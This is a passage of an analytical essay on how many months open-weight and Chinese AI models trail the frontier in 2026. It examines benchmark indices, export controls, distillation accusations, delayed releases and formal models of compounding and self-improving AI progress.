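Raschka's series, from May 2024 to December 2026, is the longest measured in a single way. He uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index between versions.

Most of the lags at release that Raschka reports are between two and six months. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, was 64. The first and last of these lags are nearly the same, though the releases were two and a quarter years apart, so the lag at release shows no sign of growing on this index. But such an index mostly uses benchmarks that developers know well, and Ihle's private tests showed much longer lags.

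Amazon Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Its score of 323 was level with Claude Fable 5 from June. The best American open-weight model therefore trailed the best Chinese one by about three months, and what people call the open-weight lag is now mostly the lag of Chinese companies.

The figure for Kimi K3 shows how much a release-day lag leaves out. If Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised, the 95 days reach back to 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. The running lag can then be worked out for any later date, on the assumption that no other open-weight model overtook Kimi K3 on this index before November:

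| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Running lag |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| 16 October | Kimi K3 | 176 days |
| 3 November | Kimi K3 | 194 days |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

On 3 November the open-weight models were more than six months behind, and a day later they were two months behind. The average over all 130 days is 129 days, a little over four months. Someone measuring in mid-October would have got nearly six months from this index, close to the six to seven that Epoch AI reported then for cybersecurity. (GLM-5.3 came out in August, and if it scored above Kimi K3 the peak would have been lower.)

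The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. The model was 52 days behind as a Chinese model, counting from the first date, and 64 days behind as an open-weight model, counting from the second.

That autumn the gap in scores grew much faster than the lag in time, roughly quadrupling while the running lag grew by six weeks. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model, or one about to become open-weight, had scored so high against the frontier before. EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) that six weeks later Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11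 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. A new version of the index could explain part of the change, but Claude Fable 5.2 had come out in between and set new records elsewhere too.

### The ECI and Mythos Preview

Epoch AI last compared open-weight and closed models on the general ECI in May, when the average lag was four months. The top score has risen a lot since then. Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November, and Bogaart and colleagues give the previous record as 169, by GPT-6 Astra.

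GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in late April, scored about 162 in the figures Epoch AI published in September. The rise from there to 174 took 200 days, a rate of about 22 points a year, compared with 14 in the earlier trend. The rate depends heavily on the last point, and Epoch AI warns that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. Epoch AI also changed its method between publishing the two scores, which moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average. At 22 points a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of more than 7 points, compared with fewer than 5 at the earlier rate.

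Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index, which allows a rough estimate of its ECI score. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as strong as Fable 5.1 on the ECI too, it scores below Astra's 169 and more than 5 points below Fable 5.2. At the recent rate of progress, that is a lag of roughly three months or more, consistent with the 93-day lag on the Progress Index.

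The agreement deserves only limited confidence, because the two families of index rank the closed models differently. On the ECI, Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Opus 5.5. On the October Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 was five points above Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro was two points above Astra. Measuring a lag requires only the correct order of the models, but in autumn 2026 that order depended on the choice of tests.

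Whether any open-weight or Chinese model has caught up with Mythos Preview also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 clearly had not in June, when it scored 42% on PortBench to Mythos Preview's 80%. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, well above the 323 that Raschka gives as the level of Fable 5, the public model that followed Mythos Preview. If Fable 5 was at least as capable as the preview, an open-weight model had probably reached Mythos Preview's general level by 4 November, six to seven months after Anthropic announced it. There is no comparable evidence of catching up on held-out coding tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below Opus 4.6, a model two months older than Mythos Preview.

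## Other causes of a longer or shorter lag: chips, distillation and unreleased models

In the second half of 2026 the best open-weight models stayed two to seven months behind the frontier on most tests, even though the frontier had begun advancing faster. AI assistance may have had little effect on the lag, or it may have lengthened the lag while something else shortened it. The measured lag can change with the followers' access to chips, how much they learn from the leaders' outputs and how long finished models wait before release. Some Chinese companies also don't release the weights of their best models, which lengthens the lag of open-weight models but not the lag of Chinese models overall.

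### Chips

A company with fewer chips trains smaller models and tests fewer ideas. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay from Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Most research spending goes on experiments rather than the final training run that produces a model. Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax and Zhipu, which disclosed their research spending when they prepared to sell shares to the public. A follower that could copy every good idea should need fewer experiments than the company it copies, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Zhipu does not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

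How far a shortage of chips should set a follower back depends on how fast the leaders' computing power grows. A follower with a fixed fraction of that power reaches each scale of training a fixed time later:

lag from fewer chips = 12 months × ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) / ln(yearly growth)

If the computation used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, followers with a tenth as much as the leaders would lag by 20 months. The fourfold rate is an assumption, but the measured lags are so much shorter that followers must get more out of each operation than the leaders did, probably by copying.

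The formula also shows why a steady shortage gives a steady lag. American export controls on advanced chips date from October 2022, before GPT-4 came out, so they help explain why a lag exists but not why it would change. Epoch AI guesses that the overall shortage has stayed about the same and that this is why the lag has too, though the gap in training computation alone has grown somewhat. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the think tank RAND, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025 despite China having far fewer chips, but none did on the ECI.

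Epoch AI thinks the shortage could grow in the near term, because American companies are building data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each while export controls hold Chinese companies back. It thinks the American lead is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing.

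A company with more chips can also get more out of AI assistance, because it can run more agents. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one, and that of a leading American laboratory over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Parrack thinks the smaller ratio may make research about 1.9 times as fast, even if both laboratories have equally good AI. Cotra's model, which weights labour and computing power equally, would give a similar figure, the square root of 3.5. So if the lag did grow, some of the growth could come from AI assistance that only the company with more chips can run, and a record of lags cannot separate the effect of chips from that of AI assistance.

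### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not import. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule against this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) equates that to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The threshold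 applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one.

One unit is a trillion operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is therefore 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A data centre just below it, running at 40% of its top speed, would need about four months to repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024. That much computing power is enough for many experiments but not for training a new flagship model with trillions of parameters.

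Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also extends licence requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the rule took effect, so the rule did not affect any of the lags measured up to that release.

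Moonshot is especially exposed to US chip curbs because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The News International reports that it has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell processors in an Indonesian data centre. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, compared with six months now, if it loses all overseas computing power.

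A longer interval between releases lengthens the average running lag even if each new model comes out as close to the frontier as the last one. The average is the lag at release plus half the interval, so going from six months to twelve adds three months. The full three months would apply only if Moonshot were the only follower. In 2026 Moonshot and Zhipu took turns at the top of the open-weight models, and a rival's release between two of Moonshot's would reduce the lag again.

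But Zhipu is also behind schedule. It had planned to release the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November, and the new rule could delay that model into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November it instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models three or four times that size.

### How copying shortens a lag

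Followers copy ideas as well as outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, working from few public details. Copying an idea takes time even for a company that understands it at once, because a new training run lasts about three months. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than seven weeks after the full o1, but DeepSeek had known since the release of o1-preview, four months before R1, that the approach worked.

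Distillation affects the lag more directly. In the strict sense, a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next word. In the looser sense common in the dispute between American and Chinese companies, a developer trains its model on the written answers of a rival's model. A model learns nothing through reinforcement learning from a problem it always fails, so examples of successful work from a stronger model can save many attempts. Epoch AI doubts that such examples can replace the follower's own reinforcement learning, which a model probably still needs to reason well on a wide range of tasks.

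Distillation needs little text. DeepSeek's work on R1 shows that about 4 billion tokens are enough to teach a model's reasoning to smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

DeepSeek's smaller models, which it built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, show how uneven the benefit can be. Their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on the science test GPQA Diamond were:

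| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where guessing alone gives 25%. These models' lag behind the frontier would therefore look much shorter on MATH than on GPQA.

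### The size of the effect

Nobody has a good estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining computation needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH and severalfold on GPQA. Across a broad range of tests, it weakly guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it.

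The earlier formula converts this guess into months. If "several times" means three, a tenfold shortage shrinks to 3.3-fold. With computation growing fourfold a year, the lag would fall from 20 months to 10. If better training methods are also counted, so that the frontier's effective computation grows tenfold a year, the lag would fall from 12 months to 6. Distillation would then shorten the lag by about six to ten months, but this range depends on two assumed growth rates and a weak guess.

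Researchers at DeepSeek, who should know more, gave a smaller estimate. According to The News International, they estimated internally in October that their lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they completely lost access to distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) repeats the 9-month figure. By that estimate, distillation would shorten DeepSeek's lag by 3 to 6 months.

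The DeepSeek estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures, since Anthropic attributes only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. At 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its own small models. Either DeepSeek learned mostly from other American models, Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's activity, or the researchers were thinking of less direct ways of copying.

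The benefit of distillation also varies over time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Claude became far more valuable to copy with Opus 4.6, which was unusually good at agent work, and predicts that this advantage will fade over the following months as rivals catch up.

### The accusations

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, and Anthropic did the same on 23 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. On 23 April the White House alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips.

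Anthropic published the most detailed figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, lists at least 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot, 28.8 million for Alibaba and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic dated Alibaba's activity to between 22 April and 5 June. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. In September, Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges, this time naming Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

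The September figure is about twelve times the total for February, when Anthropic named MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. This comparison probably overstates the growth, because the counts cover different periods and companies, and a company finds more exchanges when it looks harder. If Anthropic blocked most of the exchanges it intercepted, the September figure also overstates how much they helped the followers. SCSP describes all the earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

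In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings and consulted the leading American developers, but the companies they name as sources of documents are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, which use Chinese models but do not train them. Their documents can show why American companies adopted the models, but hardly how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

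SCSP is just as worried about distillation but more careful on this point, recognising real engineering gains in China and warning that benchmark scores cannot separate them from the effects of copying. Its chart of the ECI shows the gap between American and Chinese models falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, more than a year before the Alibaba campaign.

Few replies from the accused companies are on record. Zhipu did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the delay to GLM-5.5. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips. mtslive, in *America First*, thinks Kimi K3 "is definitely borrowing something" from American models but credits Chinese teams with techniques that American laboratories now use.

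### Why some scores rise more than others

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses distillation to explain why Kimi K3 did very well on general and coding tests but scored 32% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would have collected many examples of ordinary programming but few of advanced hacking. The British and American institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so they measured skills that customers, and anyone copying the models, could rarely see.

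The explanation is plausible, but Chinese models were already weak in cybersecurity in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, when DeepSeek may have trained less for it. GLM-5.3 fits the explanation less well. Anthropic found it comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, but only a small group of approved organisations could use Mythos Preview, so Zhipu could hardly have collected many of its answers. GLM-5.3 must have reached this level mostly by other means, perhaps including answers from other American models.

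Distillation could also explain part of the difference that *How far behind are open models?* finds between public and private benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may be more likely to do well on particular benchmarks but less well in general. But training on material that resembles the public tests would produce the same pattern without distillation.

Distillation also matters to the question of AI assistance because it makes the follower's speed depend on the leader's. If AI assistance helps the leader build a better model, the follower soon has a better teacher and gets some of the gain after a delay. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate homegrown Chinese capabilities from those derived from the United States through, for example, distillation, smuggled chips and the use of American models as assistants.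 They ask what the lag would look like if American companies slowed down. The same dependence would keep the measured lag short if those companies sped up.

By autumn 2026, distillation was becoming harder. One source told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against it had contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. Less distillation should therefore lengthen the lag from late 2026 onwards.

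### Unreleased models

A lag counts from the day a company releases a model, but the company finishes it earlier. The correction is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If the measured lag is five months, but the leader held its model back for three months and the follower for one, the true lag is seven months. If these delays stay the same over time, the measured lag is always off by the same amount and its trend is still right. A change in the delays can hide a change in the lag or make it seem to change when it hasn't.

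The best-documented delay is for Claude Mythos Preview. SemiAnalysis estimates it at 114 days, from mid-February 2026 to the release of Fable 5 in June. From April, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, counts 37 days between the launches of Fable 5 and Kimi K3, which outscored Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's agent tests. Adding the 114-day delay gives a lag of about five months, minus any time Moonshot held back its own model. The article also says the length of software tasks that AI can handle doubles about every four months, so the delay alone hid nearly one doubling.

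The lag was probably shorter than five months, because Anthropic may have kept improving Mythos between February and June. If so, Kimi K3 caught up with a better model than the Mythos of mid-February.

It is much less clear whether leaders now hold models back for longer than before. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a version of it about four months later, in April 2025, which is as long as the delay for Mythos. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI had also finished o1 some time before announcing it. Companies rarely publish when they finish a model, and two or three well-known cases are weak evidence of the typical delay.

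Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A pause in training slows the frontier and shortens the actual lag, but a finished model that is never released adds to the hidden lead.

The followers seem to wait less before releasing a finished model. In late November, Zhipu was still training GLM-5.5 and had hoped to release it by the end of the year, which would leave only a few weeks between the end of training and release. If Chinese companies generally wait about a month, the correction to their lag depends almost entirely on how long American companies wait.

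Holding a model back can also lengthen the true lag, because followers cannot distil a model they cannot use. Epoch AI lists this among the main limits on distillation. A leader that kept its best model for its own researchers would look closer to its followers than it was, while pulling further ahead of them. Its researchers would also have a better assistant.

### When Chinese companies keep their models closed

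The lags of open-weight and Chinese models move together only as long as the best Chinese models are open-weight. Alibaba has published most of its models but kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and by April 2026 it showed signs of keeping more of them closed. Baidu gave up its closed approach for ERNIE 4.5 after the success of R1, while Meta, the leading open-weight developer of 2024, reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first.

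Withholding weights or publishing them late has had little effect on the lag so far. In March 2026 the best Chinese model on the Arena, which was not open-weight, was only 10 rating points ahead of the best open-weight one, enough to win about 51% of the votes between them. Moonshot's delay in publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro added only twelve days.

The effect could become much larger. The House committees say that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 1 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was 91 days behind on the Progress Index, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind. If every Chinese company had kept its 2026 models closed, the open-weight lag on that date would have been up to 84 days longer,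 even with Chinese models just as capable.

### What could hide a widening, and what could imitate one

| Cause | Effect on the measured lag | When it changed | Rough size | Could hide or imitate an effect of AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | longer, but steady while the shortage is steady | October 2022 | up to 20 months before any copying | imitate, if the shortage grows |
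| Rule on remote access to chips | longer | November 2026 | about 3 months, if a group's major releases come half as often | imitate |
| More distillation | shorter | probably during 2026 | 3 to 10 months in total | hide |
| Safeguards against distillation | longer | autumn 2026 | 3 to 6 months if nothing gets through | imitate |
| Longer delays before leaders release models | shorter than the true lag | unclear; Mythos in 2026 | up to 114 days | hide |
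| Chinese companies keeping models closed | longer for open-weight models only | gradually since 2024 | up to 3 months | imitate |

New methods can also widen the gap in a way that looks like the effect of AI assistance. SemiAnalysis describes cycles in which each new era (early scaling, reasoning, agents) begins with a wider gap. The gap widened in autumn 2025, too early for AI assistance to be the cause, and this could be the start of such a cycle.

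The causes likely to hide a widening of the lag were all strongest between about February and October 2026, the first months in which AI assistance could have lengthened it. If the frontier had sped up 1.4-fold, as METR estimated for all developers, the lag would have grown by about two months by October. A modest increase in the benefit from distillation, or the delay of Mythos alone, would be enough to cancel that growth.

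Distillation could have hidden growth in the lag, though, only if it became more useful during the year. If it shortened the lag by five months in both 2025 and 2026, it didn't hide any growth. Anthropic's rising counts suggest more copying, but better detection could explain part of the rise. The delay in releasing Mythos hid a lead only until Fable 5 came out in June. A delayed release could explain the short lag in November only if Anthropic or OpenAI was by then holding back another model of similar strength.

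From November 2026, the chip rule, the safeguards against distillation and any further turn to closed models would all lengthen the lag rather than shorten it, just as models built with much more AI assistance come out. The lag between American and Chinese models could then grow by several months in 2027 even if AI assistance added nothing to it.

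## What past lags can show about compounding progress

On the index that Raschka uses, the best open-weight model was about as many months behind the frontier at release in November 2026 as in July 2024, although frontier progress had sped up in between. This steady lag does not rule out compounding progress, because compounding guarantees a growing gap in capability but can leave the lag in months unchanged.

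### Why compounding can leave the lag unchanged

Suppose that the speed at which a company improves its models depends only on how good its models already are. In symbols,

dx/dt = f(x)

Here x is the level of capability, dx/dt is the speed at which it rises, and f is the rule that gives the speed at each level. Progress compounds if the speed is greater at higher levels. The same rule applies to the leader and the follower, but the follower started later.

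The time a company needs for each small step in capability depends only on where the step lies on the scale, so both companies take equally long over it. A follower that starts five months after the leader therefore finishes every step five months later. This holds for any rule f, so the lag stays at five months whether progress is steady, speeding up gently or exploding.

In the following example, each level takes half as long as the one before:

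| Level | Time needed | Leader gets there in | Follower gets there in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | month 8 | month 13 |
| 2 | 4 months | month 12 | month 17 |
| 3 | 2 months | month 14 | month 19 |
| 4 | 1 month | month 15 | month 20 |

The follower is five months behind in both month 8 and month 15, but the gap grows from about 0.6 of a level to 2.5 levels.

The same thing happens if the frontier speeds up smoothly. If its speed doubles every six months, a follower five months behind trails by

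gap = (6 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−5/6)) ≈ 3.8

months of progress at today's speed. (The figure is below five because the leader was slower when it covered that ground.) A year later the frontier moves four times as fast, and the same five-month lag is worth 15.2 months of progress at today's speed.

Compounding progress can increase a project's lead in ideas without increasing its lead in time. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project which keeps its discoveries secret will increase its lead, because a project with more ideas finds new ones faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused the two kinds of lead. He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway. If one enters the ramp three seconds after the other, it will still be three seconds behind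 on the highway, though the distance between them will have grown.

Even if a better model takes time to speed up research, the follower still repeats the leader's path, as long as the delay is the same for both companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a delay in its model of self-improvement.

Lags also cannot show compounding because they stay the same when the capability scale is stretched or squeezed, while the same history can look linear or explosive depending on the scale. Evidence of compounding has to come from the frontier's own speed, such as the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

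METR's estimate implies an extra 0.29 months of lag per month only if the follower never speeds up too. If the follower gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same level, the lag does not grow. So if the American lead is measured in months, McGuire's claim that AI assistance may be widening it holds only if American companies get more out of AI at a given level than Chinese companies do when they reach that level later.

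### What makes the lag shrink or grow

In practice, a company's speed also depends on its chips, its money and what it can learn from others. Resources that grow equally for everyone shorten the lag, because the follower reaches each level later, when chips are more plentiful, and so gets through it faster. If growing resources double both companies' speed every year, on top of any compounding, a five-month lag falls to 2.3 months within a year.

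Published research works in much the same way. Kokotajlo imagines that 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public discoveries, which help its rival too. In this scenario, the leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

If a leak lets the follower learn in a day what took the leader two months, the follower's lag falls by two months and then stays at the new level, as long as the companies are otherwise equal. A method that the leader keeps secret lengthens the lag by the months the follower spends rediscovering it.

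A constant disadvantage lengthens the lag at a steady rate. A follower with fewer chips, for example, might always move at 90% of the speed the leader had at the same level. In 12 months it would make the progress that took the leader 10.8 months, so a 5-month lag would grow to 6.2 months. The lag would also grow by 1.2 months every year under any other rule f, even if progress compounds.

The follower might instead move at 90% of the leader's speed on the same date, if it relied mostly on the leader's ideas and outputs and so sped up whenever the leader did. If the frontier's speed doubles every six months, the lag then falls from 5 months to 1.8 in a year. The gap in progress, measured in months of progress at today's speed, still grows from 3.8 to 6.4.

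| Assumption about the follower | Lag now | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same speed as the leader at the same level | 5 months | 5 months |
| Same rule, but growing resources double both speeds every year | 5 months | 2.3 months |
| 90% of the leader's speed at the same level | 5 months | 6.2 months |
| 53% of the leader's speed at the same level | 5 months | 10.7 months |
| 90% of the leader's speed on the same date, with the frontier doubling its speed every six months | 5 months | 1.8 months |

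The 53% comes from Parrack's estimate that greater computing power may let a leading American laboratory do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart. The lag would grow that quickly only if faster research turned fully into faster progress and the follower copied nothing.

### Published models of compounding

Most published models of compounding estimate whether a single developer's progress would keep speeding up. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the day AI can fully replace human researchers at an AI company. They hold the company's computing power constant and model only software, meaning algorithms, data and everything else that gets more out of the same chips.

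Two forces compete in their model. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research doesn't become twice as fast, because the researchers partly duplicate each other's work and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Meanwhile, each further improvement is harder to find. The parameter r is the strength of the first force divided by the strength of the second. Each doubling of software then changes the time needed for the next one:

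next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates without any new chips, and if r is below 1, progress slows. The size of the change also depends on the exponent p, which measures how strongly progress responds to more AI researchers. Assuming p is 0.5, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling 6% shorter than the last, and an r of 0.8 makes it 9% longer.

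Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assume it declines as software nears its physical limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. If three years of progress happened in one year, a five-month lag would equal 15 months of progress at the recent pace. If ten years of progress did, the same lag would equal 50 months, which is longer than the three years between GPT-3.5 and o3.

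Past lags contain no information about r. If the leader and the follower have the same r, the lag stays the same whether r is 0.4 or 3.6.

The value of r is also disputed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that allowing for scarce computing power cuts one estimate by about two-thirds, to below 1. In a similar analysis using the ECI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think it is rising.

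Cunningham and colleagues' figure is a 9% gain in research productivity per point. At that rate, a gap of 8 points, Epoch AI's average for early 2026, would make the leader's research about twice as productive as the follower's on the same day (1.09⁸ ≈ 2). The lag could still stay constant, because the follower gets the same boost once it has gained those 8 points.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also lets computing power grow. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers, a skill the group calls research taste, and finally improves itself without human help. Once coding is automated, experiments limit progress, and better taste gets more out of each one. Progress can keep accelerating through taste alone if taste improves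 faster than new ideas become harder to find. One of the forecasters gives a 30% chance that AI would go from automating coding to far surpassing humans at almost everything in under a year.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a less detailed model. In its simulations, software progress is very fast but slower than exponential, even as AI takes over nearly all the research.

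Trammell (2026), who heads economics research at Epoch AI, thinks all such models lack a parameter for how well research can be divided into useful parallel tasks and the results combined. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore adds this parameter.

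If that ability improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising forever. Trammell concludes that past growth rates can rule out an explosion but cannot establish that one will come.

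His argument also matters for followers, though he does not discuss them. A leader with more chips can run more agents, but the extra agents add little if they mostly repeat each other's work. So a follower with a third as many agents might move at much more than a third of the leader's speed.

### A model with a follower

Those models give no lag, because they follow one developer or the frontier as a whole. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes a follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model to study agreements to pause AI development. The follower's speed has two parts:

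follower's speed = its own research + 10.6% of the gap per month

The second part represents ideas that spread from the leader. It grows with the gap, so the follower speeds up when the leader pulls away. The follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. At the same level and date, the follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's.

A follower that copies the leader looks like an equal competitor while the leader keeps advancing. If the leader stopped, Gan's follower would need 12 months to close its six-month lag, because it would have less left to copy as it got closer. It would need 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. The time needed to catch up with a stopped leader is a separate measure from the lag, and it gives one answer to tilmanr and Schaeffer's question about what would happen if American companies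 slowed down.

Gan's scenario runs for 18 months, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the equations are solved with both sides at full speed, the lag falls from six months to just under five, while the gap in capability grows elevenfold. If the copying stops on the first day, the follower has not reached the leader's starting level after 18 months, so its lag exceeds 18 months. As long as the copying continues, no one could predict this from the record of lags.

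Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The 81% follows from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, which are the AI Futures Project's judgements. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds, a four-month lag would imply that 94% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. How much the follower relies on copying is therefore less certain than the general point that a follower can rely heavily on copying and still show a steady lag.

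### How long a trend would take to show

If a handicap did lengthen the lag, it would take time to show in the data. The six models that set new open-weight records on the ECI between May 2025 and April 2026 were 3.3 to 8.0 months behind at release, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 1.7 months. A follower moving at 90% of the leader's speed would fall another 1.2 months behind in a year, which is less than that standard deviation.

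Suppose a new record-holder comes out every two months and the scatter in the lags stays the same. After one year, the slope of a straight line fitted through the lags would have a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 2.4 months a year, twice the trend itself. After two years, the standard error would be 0.85 months a year. The trend would take about two and a half years to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously. If the lag instead grew by 0.29 months every month, reaching that threshold would take about 15 months, but AI assistance could have lengthened the lag only since February 2026.

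These estimates assume that the measurement method stays the same. Switching between tests can change a lag by six months. The scores are also uncertain. In the table Epoch AI published at the end of 2025, the interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 spans more than five points, or about four and a half months of frontier progress at 14 points a year.

### Is the record reassuring?

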